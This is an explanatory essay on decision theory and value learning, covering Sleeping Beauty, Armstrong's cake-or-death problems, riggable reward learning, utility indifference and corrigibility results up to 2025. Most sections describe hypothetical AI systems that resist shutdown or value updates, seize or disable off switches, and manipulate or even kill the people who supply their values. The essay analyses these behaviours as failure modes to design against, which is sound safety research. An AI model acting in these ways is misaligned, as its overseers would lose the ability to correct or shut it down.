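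Not knowing which copy it is can sometimes help a causal agent do well when it faces a predictor. Newcomb's problem resembles Schwarz's case of the two boxes, except that the second box is closed. The predictor might simulate the agent to see what it will do, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* starts from the idea that the agent may be that simulation. If it is, taking only the closed box would cause the predictor to put a million dollars in it. But the simulated agent has a reason to do this only if it cares what the real agent receives.

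### Sleeping Beauty as a bet

The Sleeping Beauty problem helps show how much depends on such caring. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She doesn't know what day it is when she wakes. Halfers hold that she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, since she always knew she would wake. Thirders hold that she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many experiments only a third of wakings follow heads.

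Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the puzzle into a purchase. At every waking someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the highest price *x* she would pay. She will give the same answer each time, so on tails she buys twice. If she cares about her total winnings, the policy of buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

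which is positive for any price below 2/3. If she treats Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's as two people and cares about their average winnings, it is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and she pays at most 1/2. Both calculations give the coin even odds. They differ only in whether the second coupon adds to what she cares about.

An updating Beauty needs a credence in tails and a view about whether her choice now is evidence about what she chooses at her other waking. If she cares about the total, these are the highest prices she would pay under the four combinations.

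| Credence in tails | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (halfer) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 (thirder) | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and again when she assumes that buying now means buying on both days. She therefore buys a coupon at 75p and loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. The causal halfer errs the other way and turns down profitable coupons at 60p. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that when payouts simply add up, a causal thirder always maximises the expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. It also discusses a more complicated game by Shaw (2013), who argues that the thirder chooses wrongly in it under either decision theory.

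### How copies care about one another

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does not use anthropic credences, which are those an agent reaches by reasoning from the fact of its own existence or position. It instead uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's preferences, and what the agent can assume about how its decisions match those of others.

Armstrong calls this last kind of assumption a linking, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming for two identical Beauties, but "we will decide in opposite ways" is false even if both believe it. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It also covers agents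 that aren't identical, though he leaves open how they should divide the gains from cooperation.

Selfish copies are harder to handle than generous ones. Suppose the experimenters create one person if a coin lands heads, either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White with equal chance, and both if it lands tails. The two are identical apart from their names. A Beauty who values only her own body neither gains nor loses anything in a heads world where Snow White exists in her place. If Beauty instead identifies with anyone psychologically the same as her, she values whoever exists on heads, but she still ignores Snow White on tails.

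| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all copies | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average winnings of the copies | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own body only | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Herself on tails, whoever exists on heads | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

For the selfish cases, Armstrong has to assume that two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choice. He admits a causal decision theorist could object that this principle builds in evidential reasoning. He replies that every selfish copy would want the others to follow the principle.

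The average also depends on who else Beauty includes in it. If she cares equally about ten bystanders who never see a coupon, her highest price rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches two thirds of a pound as the number of bystanders grows. A UDT agent's utility function has to score whole histories, so it must specify who is included. The goal "as much as possible for me" can't be used to score a history until someone has settled who counts as "me" in it.

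### Credence and caring

Beauty might pay up to 2/3 for the coupon because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and considers only the coupon in her hand, or because she gives the coin even odds and cares about both wakings. Armstrong points out that an observer therefore can't infer either her theory of self-locating probability or her decision theory from her choices.

This ambiguity isn't confined to copies. Let *P(w)* be the probability an agent gives to a world, *c(w)* the weight it puts on what happens there, and *v(w, a)* the value in that world of taking action *a*. The agent picks the action that maximises

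Σ_w P(w) × c(w) × v(w, a)

The choice depends only on the product of *P(w)*, the probability the agent assigns to world *w*, and *c(w)*, how much it cares about that world. An agent that thinks a world half as likely but cares about it twice as much therefore behaves identically. Watching the two agents learn doesn't distinguish them either, because new evidence multiplies each world's probability by the same factor for both, namely how likely the evidence was in that world.

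A woman is baking for a single guest, who will be either Ann or Bob. She is indifferent between making one slice that only Ann can eat and two slices that only Bob can eat. She may like them equally and think Ann is twice as likely to come, or she may think they are equally likely to come and care twice as much about Ann. A kitchen machine learns her values from these choices, then finds out that the chances are even. If she likes the guests equally, the machine should start treating them alike, but if she cares more about Ann, it should go on favouring Ann. The machine can't tell which is true from her original choices without some further assumption. It could ask her, or it could watch her serve both guests at one table, if it can assume that she cares about each as much in company as alone.

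The same trade-off appears in the value-loading formula, which multiplies the probability of each world by the utility assigned to it. Suppose a cake-or-death machine assigns equal probability to its makers wanting cake and wanting death, but scores each cake as two units and each death as one. Before it asks them which they want, it acts exactly like a machine that scores both at one unit and assigns a two-thirds probability to cake. A designer who rescales one candidate value relative to another therefore also changes the odds on which the machine seems to act.

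With enough copies, the odds an agent appears to assign become absurd. In Nick Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher, the universe holds either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics has not settled which. The philosopher reasons like a thirder and offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. Suppose philosophers make up the same share of observers in both universes and each faces the same bet. A UDT agent that wants to maximize the philosophers' total winnings also accepts those odds, even though it considers the two universes equally likely, because a trillion trillion times as many philosophers place the bet in the larger one. If it wants to maximize their average winnings instead, it requires even odds.

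### What the agent should believe

One participant in the discussion of Dai's post, apparently Dai himself, found UDT unsatisfying as an account of belief because it produces the right instruction for the driver without assigning a probability to his being at the first exit. A person at an unfamiliar junction surely has some idea of where he is, and we might expect a theory of rationality to provide a way to judge whether that idea is reasonable.

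Another participant replied that the driver can't use the probability of being at the first exit to choose how often to drive on, because that probability depends on his choice. Once he has settled on driving on 2/3 of the time, he can work out that the probability is 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a similar answer, that "being at the second exit" can't be a state of the world in Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, because a state must not depend on what the agent does.

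That reply works for the driver but not for Beauty, who wakes once or twice whatever she decides. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for her problem. Long-run frequency can't settle the dispute, because tails accounts for half of the experiments and two thirds of the wakings. Arguments that a given probability leads to sure betting losses can't settle it either without an assumption about how much the copies value each other.

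The choice of what to count can change which bets an agent should accept. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a passenger in a car that drives on at each of two identical exits with probability 1/2. At the start he gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an exit he gives it 1/3, although he was certain to reach an exit and has learnt nothing new. Offered a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both, he would refuse it at the start but buy it at an exit. Both choices are right, because buying at exits gives him two winning tickets on trips that pass both. A UDT agent compares the same policies by counting tickets, and finds that buying at every exit is worth $5 a trip on average.

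A UDT agent can also report a credence if it is rewarded for accuracy. Suppose Beauty must state a probability *q* for tails at each waking and is penalized (1 − *q*)² if the coin landed tails or *q*² if it landed heads. Her best answer is 2/3 if the penalties are summed over wakings and 1/2 if they are averaged within each experiment. UDT doesn't determine what Beauty ought to believe regardless of the penalties, if there is a fact about that.

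## What goes wrong when an agent's values change as it learns

The naive value changer acts on its current utility function until some piece of evidence, such as an answer from its makers, replaces that function with another, and then acts on the new one. The absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty, by contrast, lose track of where they are but want the same things throughout.

Suppose such a machine owns an object Y, but today it values X at over $1 more than Y. A trader charges it $1 to swap. The trader knows that an update tonight will make the machine value Y at over $1 more than X, so tomorrow he charges it another $1 to swap back. The machine then owns Y again and is $2 poorer. Unless it benefited from having X overnight, both its old and new utility functions rank this outcome below keeping Y all along.

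The trader has found a money pump. *Money pumping*, a LessWrong post, argues that agents are vulnerable to such schemes only to the extent that they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Yet the machine can satisfy all four axioms on each day, and its preferences form a circle only when the two days are combined. A single change of values earns the trader $2, but a machine whose values flipped back and forth every week would lose $2 a week.

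A machine that was merely unsure what it ought to want could also trade twice, if it bought X on good evidence and then learned that Y was right. But buying X gave it a real chance of a benefit, so the $2 was not a pointless loss. If it had known on the first day what it would learn on the second, it would have kept Y. A naive value changer that considers only the current trade buys X even when it knows about the update.

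An agent that looks ahead is protected from the trader, because if it foresees that it will buy Y back tomorrow, it can see that paying $1 for X today gets it nothing. But looking ahead can also give it a reason to resist its makers by stopping the update. If X is worth $5 more to it than Y, it can pay $1 for X and $3 to have the update cancelled, and by today's values it is still $1 better off.

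### Why the machine would rather not ask

Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!* gives a numerical example of this resistance. The machine from the opening example still thinks it equally likely that each cake is worth one unit or that each death is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks the programmer, it will do whatever he recommends.

The value-loading formula weights each candidate utility function by P(C(u) | w), the probability that it is correct in world *w*. The naive version instead uses P(C(u) | e, a), which depends on the evidence so far and the action the machine is considering. This weight is the same in every world that might follow from asking, so the cake utility function gets a weight of 0.5 even in the world where the programmer has just said "cake". The machine scores its options as follows.

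- If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one, which scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an even chance of hearing "death" and causing three, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The average is 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which score 1.5, rather than bake a cake for 0.5.

It would therefore give up as much as half a unit to avoid a free question. If it could make only one of either thing, both options would score 0.5, so it would have no reason to avoid the question or to ask it.

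This is the naive value changer's error. Armstrong calls it obvious in this example but easy to make without noticing. Restoring P(C(u) | w) corrects the error. The machine then gives full weight to a cake in the world where it hears "cake" and to three deaths in the world where it hears "death", so asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5.

### Choosing which answer to hear

The corrected machine still misbehaves if it can predict the answer. Suppose it works out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split because nobody has told it the answer, and three deaths still score 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. This is the sophisticated cake-or-death problem, and Armstrong compares the machine's ignorance to plausible deniability.

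If the machine could instead make three cakes or one death, it would seek the answer it already expects. Three cakes score 1.5 while its values are split between cake and death, and 3 once the programmer has confirmed cake, so it would give up as much as 1.5 units to get the confirmation. In both cases it moves toward the values it can most easily satisfy.

The machine may also be able to choose who answers. The LessWrong post *cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a hundred Happy Harrys, who all say "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who says "death". If one answer settles the matter and the machine can make one cake or three deaths, asking a Harry is worth 1 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the machine seeks out Gertrude.

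Armstrong suggests that a machine could use less obvious methods, such as questioning people when they are tired, wording its questions ambiguously, or choosing its hypothetical cases with care. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. A machine that generalises from simple examples could present whichever case leads to the rule it wants. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that the machine might change the order in which it processes evidence, which its programmers would find hard to detect. At the other extreme, it might replace the people it is supposed to consult with constructs that meet its program's definition of a human.

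One commenter on the 2012 post couldn't see how the sophisticated problem arises, since a machine that knows the programmer would say "cake" should already know that it is in a world where cake is right. The reply was that a machine that doesn't ask is in a separate world where nobody has spoken, rather than in the "cake" world or the "death" world. The commenter then observed that the problem seems to go away if a description of a world also includes what would have happened had the machine acted differently. In a world where the programmer would have said "cake", cake can then be right whether or not anyone asks him, and three deaths score nothing. This diagnosis seems right. The faulty value map makes the right answer depend on the programmer actually speaking, when it should depend on whatever in the world determines what he would say.

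### Conservation of expected moral evidence

Armstrong's remedy is a condition on how the machine updates its values, modelled on a fact about ordinary beliefs. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a known direction. If it is about to observe either *o* or its opposite, then for any hypothesis *h*

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h)

The two products are the probability that *h* and *o* are both true and the probability that *h* is true and *o* is false, so they add up to the probability of *h*. LessWrong writers call this conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong describes it as the probabilistic version of Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that an agent that knows its future probability estimates should adopt them now.

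The corresponding condition for values is conservation of expected moral evidence. For any two actions *a* and *b*, and every candidate utility function *u*,

E[ P(C(u)) | a ] = E[ P(C(u)) | b ]

Each side is the probability the machine expects, on average, to assign to *u* being correct after it takes that action. In 2012 Armstrong compared each action with the machine's current estimate, P(C(u)). He later changed the formula because it gave too much weight to the default of doing nothing, which is also an action.

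The machine can still learn under this condition. If it can't predict what the programmer will say, asking will move its probability for cake to 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the average is 0.5, the same as if it stays silent. If it can predict that he will say "cake", asking would move the probability to 1, so the probability must already be 1 even if it stays silent. A cake then scores 1 and three deaths score 0 whether or not the machine asks, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

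Some readers wondered how Armstrong's machines could violate the condition, since the machines update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. He answered with the example of a child who wants to take a cookie. She is fairly sure that her parents would tell her it is wrong, so she takes it without asking. Leaving the cookie is worth 0 to her, taking it without having been told not to is worth 1, and taking it after being told not to is worth −1. If she asks and is told not to, the best she can do is leave the cookie and get 0. If she doesn't ask, she gets 1. She is a bad learner of values, but her behaviour is consistent with expected utility theory, and since these three numbers never change, nobody can pump money out of her as the trader did with the machine.

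The fact about ordinary beliefs applies only to things that don't depend on the agent's own decisions. Armstrong points out that he can't change his expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but he can easily change his estimate of what he will do in the next ten seconds. The child treats the wrongness of taking a cookie as depending on whether she asks about it. Expected utility theory allows values to depend on the agent's decisions in this way, so designers who want to prevent it must add that requirement themselves.

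A reader objected that the child is choosing the lighter punishment, not avoiding a moral fact. Parents punish a child more severely for defying a clear ruling than for failing to ask for one, partly because asking reveals that she knew. Armstrong conceded that the example wasn't perfect. The objection is probably right about most children, but a machine would behave the same way without the threat of punishment if its value map counted only what people had actually told it.

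### When the right thing is the hard thing

In 2014 Armstrong found a third problem, which conservation of expected moral evidence doesn't prevent. The machine now gets one attempt to produce either one cake or one death. One task is easy and certain to succeed, while the other is hard and succeeds with probability 0.1. The machine doesn't know which task is easy or which outcome is right, and it considers all four combinations equally likely.

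| What is right | What is easy | Score for attempting cake | Score for attempting death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | Death | 0.1 | 0 |
| Death | Cake | 0 | 0.1 |
| Death | Death | 0 | 1 |

Attempting cake and attempting death each have an expected utility of (1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.275. The machine then overhears someone it trusts say that "the true morality is the hard task". This rules out the top and bottom rows of the table. Attempting either task is now worth (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. Even if the machine later discovers which task is hard, and therefore which is right, it can't get more than 0.1.

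The machine was therefore better off, by its own estimate, before it heard the sentence. Armstrong concludes that it would rather have avoided the speaker, or manipulated or murdered him. The condition doesn't rule this out, because the probability that cake is right is 0.5 whether or not the machine hears the sentence. Cake is right in one of the two remaining rows and death in the other.

Several readers doubted that bad news gives an agent a reason to avoid hearing it. Someone who learns that her lottery ticket has lost expects less money than before, but not hearing the result wouldn't have made her any richer. Likewise, the machine gains nothing by refusing to listen if it can't predict what the speaker will say. Suppose he is equally likely to say that the right task is the easy one or the hard one. An attempt at either task would be worth 0.5 if he says the right task is easy and 0.05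 if he says it is hard. The average is 0.275, the same as the machine expects if it doesn't listen. If it could also find out which task was easy, listening would raise its expected value to (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55.

The machine therefore has a reason to avoid hearing the sentence, and so avoid the fall from 0.275 to 0.1, only if it foresees which sentence is coming but keeps scoring its options as before until it hears it. The sophisticated problem had the same fault, but here the symmetry between cake and death hides it. Armstrong replied to his readers that ordinary Bayesian agents wouldn't reject bad news, but agents that update their values in this way do.

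Armstrong's 2015 paper states the assumption explicitly. In its version, the machine can make three of one thing or one of another, and it learns which is the easy one before it acts. If it has been told nothing about which is right, it makes three of the easy thing, each counted at half weight, and scores 1.5. If it is told that the hard thing is right, it makes one of that at full weight and scores 1, so a machine that expects this answer doesn't ask. A machine that expects to be told that the easy thing is right has a strong incentive to ask, because the answer would double its score to 3.

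### The conditions for manipulation

To close the gap, Armstrong requires the expectation to stay the same given any fact *h*:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

for every action *a* and every candidate *u*. Armstrong's first sketch of this stronger condition limited it to facts that the machine's actions can't affect, and the limit seems necessary. Let *h* be "death is easy". A machine that had heard that the right thing is the hard one would then give death no chance of being right. If it knows that it would hear this, it must give death no chance even if it doesn't listen. It will end up attempting the hard task either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the speaker.

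Armstrong calls it motivated value selection when an agent manipulates the process that gives it its values. According to the paper, an agent has a motive to do this if it judges its later actions by its present values, or if it can predictably shift its values given some fact. An agent that does neither won't avoid learning about values, facts or mixtures of the two, as long as learning takes no time or resources. It wants to learn its values only so that it can act better, and wouldn't care what they were if it couldn't affect the world. Designers might want to give it extra curiosity about its values, at least early on, but Armstrong warns that it would then no longer be neutral about learning. It might, for instance, avoid a person who was likely to make it doubt what others had taught it.

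Daniel Dewey had described an agent of this general kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). *Value learners & wireheading* explains that his agent considers every possible future history of its observations and actions, and scores each one using the probabilities it would then give to the candidate utility functions. Such an agent is not a naive value changer, because it values a future cake as it will value it at the time. If it can choose between one cake and three deaths, and has no idea what the programmer will say, it scores asking at 2 and so asks.

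Armstrong objects that Dewey doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. If nobody asks the programmer, the agent's history is the same whether he would have said "cake" or "death". A rule based only on what the agent was told therefore treats both answers as equally likely, and an agent that foresees "cake" will not ask and will cause three deaths. Dewey's agent is safe only if its designers supply a better rule for turning its history into values. Armstrong's stronger condition, of which he knew no earlier version, lets them check the rule. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats motivated value selection as one case of a more general problem, an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition of that function.

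Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later worked out what such a rule has to guarantee. In their example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and lets one parent's answer settle it. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses her own values by choosing whom to ask, and the learning process is riggable. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the state of the world determines the answer and asking only reveals it.

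In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent she asks, so her choice of parent doesn't change the expected answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in worlds where the parents disagree, her choice of parent determines her career. If her mother would say banking and her father medicine, no fact about the world can make the right career depend on which parent she asks.

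For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a White victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition rules this out, because given an *h* in which the coin has assigned the agent White, the switch changes the probability of its being rewarded for a White victory from 1 to 0.

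Riggable processes are worse still, because the agent may accept a certain loss on every reward function it is learning about. In the case of the child whose parents are sure to disagree, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward for either career by one unit. Asking the father would then give a higher reward for both careers, 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. But the child expects to score 9 as a banker if she asks her mother and 1 as a doctor if she asks her father, so she asks her mother. She still violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because she maximises her score in whichever career she ends up wanting.

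In 2015 Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met his stronger condition. He considered starting with rough probabilities and adjusting them until the equations held, but wasn't sure that this would work in general or withstand extreme values. He also suspected that the condition was too strong to be useful unless designers restricted the facts it covered. The paper turns instead to compensating the agent for each change in its values. According to an edit to *Proper value learning through indifference*, Paul Christiano convinced Armstrong that this compensation is enough to solve the third cake-or-death problem. A UDT agent with a suitable fixed utility function also avoids the problem.

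## Making an agent indifferent to changes in its values

Armstrong first used compensation to solve a problem about off switches. An AI that can infer its makers have an off button has a reason to take control of the button before doing anything they might object to. Some people suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define in basic terms, and that a powerful machine with a false belief may behave unpredictably.

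In 2010 he proposed changing what the machine values instead. The button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event very rarely blocks it. The designers give every world in which the signal gets through the same utility as the otherwise identical world in which it is blocked. The machine then gains nothing by guarding the button, because shutdown is worth as much to it as carrying on. The designers can do this without understanding the rest of its utility function.

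In June 2014 *Proper value learning through indifference* extended the idea from switching a machine off to changing its values. Armstrong preferred a machine that was indifferent to such changes, with any motivation to improve its values kept in a separate, adjustable component. He preferred this to a machine that was itself motivated to improve its values, because nobody could foresee how it would do so.

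### The price of a change

A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and thinks a pound does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. Someone wants her to give to Oxfam instead. If he offered to give £10 to AMF in her place, she would prefer to switch, because her own £10 would still do as much good at Oxfam as £1 at AMF. She would be indifferent if he gave £9, since 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

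An AI's designers can pay it in utility instead of money. Armstrong's agent maximises a meta-utility function *U*, made up of its current utility function *v* and a constant *C* left over from earlier changes. When *w* replaces *v*,

U = v + C becomes U = w + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w) + C

- *w* is the new utility function, which guides everything the agent does from now on.
- *E(v | v→v)* is how much *v* the agent would have expected if its values had stayed the same. For the donor this is 10.
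- *E(w | v→w)* is how much *w* it expects now that its values have changed. If the new donor counts a pound to Oxfam as 1 and a pound to AMF as 0.1, she will give to Oxfam and this is also 10.

The donor's expected score after the change is therefore 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, the same as before. A reader of the post tried a different *w*, which counts a pound to Oxfam as 1 and a pound to AMF as 10. The donor would then keep giving to AMF and score 100, but the new constants add up to 10 − 100 = −90, so her total is still 10. Because the constants are fixed once the change has happened, they don't affect what she does afterwards.

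The phrase "if its values had stayed the same" must have a meaning in the formula even when a change is practically certain. Armstrong gives it one by adding another random event, which blocks the change with a probability of 1 in 10^100. He also requires that the utility functions be bounded, or at least that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

His initial version subtracted *E(v | v→w)*, the amount of *v* to expect from an agent that has changed to *w*. This copies the donor's bargain, where the payment was 10 − 1 = 9. But after the change the agent scores itself by *w*, so a payment calculated entirely in *v* may not offset the change. If *w* = *v* − 10, the donor behaves exactly as before and gives £10 to AMF, so both expectations of *v* are 10 and she gets no compensation. Her score falls from 10 to 0, so she would resist the change even though it doesn't affect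 her behaviour. If *w* were *v* + 10, she would sacrifice up to 10 units to bring the change about. The corrected formula subtracts the expected *w* instead. When *w* = *v* − 10, this is 0, so she receives 10 in compensation and her score stays at 10.

### Three tests

Leaving out *C*, the agent's expected score once its values change is

E(w | v→w) + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w) = E(v | v→v)

The terms in *w* cancel, so before the change the agent cares only about how well *v* would do if the change never came. Armstrong tested the formula on three choices in the 2014 post and proved the results in his 2015 paper.

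The donor can give AMF £10 today or wait a month, when a sponsor will raise her gift to £15, but she knows that by then she will support Oxfam instead. She waits, because a donor whose values stayed the same would get £15 to AMF. A month later she no longer wants to give to AMF, so it receives nothing. If the later gift had been worth less than £10, she would have given today.

She might also act in advance to help her new values, for example by finding a sponsor for her future gifts to Oxfam. If this raises *w* by some amount, it raises *E(w | v→w)* by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the gain. As long as *v* is unaffected, she doesn't care whether she helps or damages her future values.

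Finally, she might be able to choose between becoming an Oxfam supporter and becoming a supporter of some third charity, with a utility function *w′*. The expected value of *w* − *E(w | v→w)* is zero, and the same is true for *w′*, so she has no preference. One reader worried that a machine would manipulate its programmers into replacing a demanding utility function with an easy one. The machine would gain nothing by doing this, because the formula subtracts all the extra utility it would expect from the easy function.

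### What indifference costs

Armstrong acknowledges that, until its values change, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this. A commenter on the 2014 post observed that many people are also fairly indifferent to changes in their values, and expect to care about different things at 80 than at 18 without trying to prevent it. But an 18-year-old who doesn't mind that her values will change may still refuse a tattoo she expects to hate later, whereas Armstrong's agent would get the tattoo if it wanted one now.

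The indifferent agent also loses money to the trader who charged the naive value changer $1 to swap Y for X and another $1 to swap back after the update. Foresight doesn't protect it, because it plans for the case in which the update fails.

Yet *U* increases. Suppose *v* values X at 2 and Y at 0, *w* values X at 0 and Y at 2, and each dollar is worth 1.

| | Value by *v* | Value by *w* | Constants added at the update | Final *U* |
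|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Y | 0 | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Buy X, then buy Y back | −2 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The agent earns the extra unit because, had its values stayed the same, it would have owned X, worth 2, for $1. Measured by *U*, nobody has exploited it. But both of the utility functions it acts on rank the result $2 below doing nothing, and the trader has the money. Compensated agents can still be made to lose in the ordinary sense, but the constants keep the loss from showing up in *U*.

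Betting makes the losses larger. According to *Double indifference is better indifference*, a 2016 post on a later version of the design, the agent will bet at any odds that it will never acquire its new values. A bookmaker who knows an update is due tonight could offer it a penny if its values stay the same, in return for everything it owns if they change. Armstrong had acknowledged the general problem by January 2015, when he titled a post *Less exploitable value-updating agent*.

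A commenter on the original proposal asked why the constants are needed, when designers could make the AI almost certain that each change won't happen. Armstrong replied that his agent has no false beliefs, because it knows the change is coming but can't gain by using that knowledge. The commenter answered that Armstrong had yet to describe a case in which the two designs behave differently. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a result that supports the commenter. If an agent can't affect the probability of an event, and its reward is constant whenever the event happens, it acts exactly like an agent that believes the event is impossible. The remaining advantage of Armstrong's design is that designers can ask the agent what it expects and get an accurate answer.

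The same commenter doubted that the constants could be based on the agent's beliefs at the time of the change. If they were, an agent that could convince itself beforehand that *v* was about to do very well would receive a larger *E(v | v→v)*.

### Saboteurs and authorised changes

Another reader objected that the agent would not resist changes made by a saboteur or an accident any more than those made by its programmers. The reader argued that the AI would passively accept whatever values someone gave it rather than learn them, and that it might even replace its utility function with a simpler one to free some memory.

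Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent only to the kinds of change its designers have listed, such as those that result from certain conversations with certain people, because only these trigger the compensating constants. The agent maximises *U*, so it defends *U* against every other change, just as an ordinary agent defends its utility function. If random noise overwrote *v*, the agent would end up pursuing something else without compensation, so it has a reason to protect its memory.

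This answers the objection for unlisted changes. The designers must still write the list, and the formula doesn't specify when or how values should change. An agent with a foolish rule for changing its values will follow it. Armstrong was also unsure in what order the agent should update when one piece of information bears on both facts and values.

Another commenter asked what happens if the people in charge of the updates are corrupt or make a mistake. Suppose the list allows any change that a named programmer requests, and a thief forces her to request one. The list allows that change, so the agent has no reason to object. Armstrong did not expect designers to state such rules perfectly. His formula removes the agent's motive to exploit gaps in a rule, but doesn't give it a motive to stop others from doing so.

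### Keeping the switch in working order

*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, sets three requirements for a switch between two utility functions. The AI should not want to prevent anyone from pressing the switch or to cause anyone to press it, and it should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Indifference is meant to satisfy the first two requirements, but it gives the agent no reason to preserve the switch. Armstrong accepted this from the start, noting that an AI might dismantle its off button if it needed the raw materials.

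*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Armstrong, a co-author, credits the paper with two objections to indifference. The agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, and it might build other agents that lack that machinery. The paper also examines several utility functions for an agent with a shutdown button and reports that none had been shown to meet all of its requirements.

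The form of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which an AI that shuts down receives the reward it expected on reaching the button. The AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but in other cases it may still have an incentive to avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one. The paper calls this version brittle and suggests giving the AI the reward it would have expected had it avoided shutdown.

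A LessWrong article, also called *Utility indifference*, describes a version that adds the best expected score under the old function and subtracts the best expected score under the new one. It reports that this version is now thought to be flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. Armstrong's formula also has a minus sign, in front of *E(w | v→w)*. The term is harmless while the new *w* exactly offsets it, but anything that made the agent respond to the subtraction alone would give it a reason to make its future values fail.

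Armstrong and O'Rourke show that compensation can work well but is delicate. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, then serves at the bar. Half of the customers are old enough, and the robot guesses correctly from their appearance two times in three. Staff check the age of one customer in a hundred. The robot loses 1 if a check exposes a mistake, loses 1 if it asks for identification itself, and gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband.

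If the robot maximises its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance. If it is compensated when it moves to the bar, the compensation cancels the income from drinks, so only the penalties affect its choice at the door. The penalties average 1/200 per customer if it gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it goes by appearance, so it goes by appearance. At the bar it then serves anyone with a wristband, as intended.

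Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted its own compensation would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected new reward, which leaves the agent a small stake in its future. The stake has to be very small, because if the robot keeps more than about a third of one per cent of its income from drinks, the extra sales outweigh the extra penalties and it goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

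### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a certain class of problems, no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in *Corrigibility*. These require an agent to shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause shutdown, pass these properties on to new agents, and otherwise pursue its goal well. In these problems, the agent can rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. The result probably doesn't apply directly to Armstrong's agent, which judges rewiring by its current utility function, not by the reward it would receive afterwards.

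*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a more constructive result. In its example, an agent crossing a grid to reach a target must pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent ignores the request. If its designers forbid it to ignore requests, it detours to press the button, and if they reward it for obeying, it circles back over the tile to trigger more requests.

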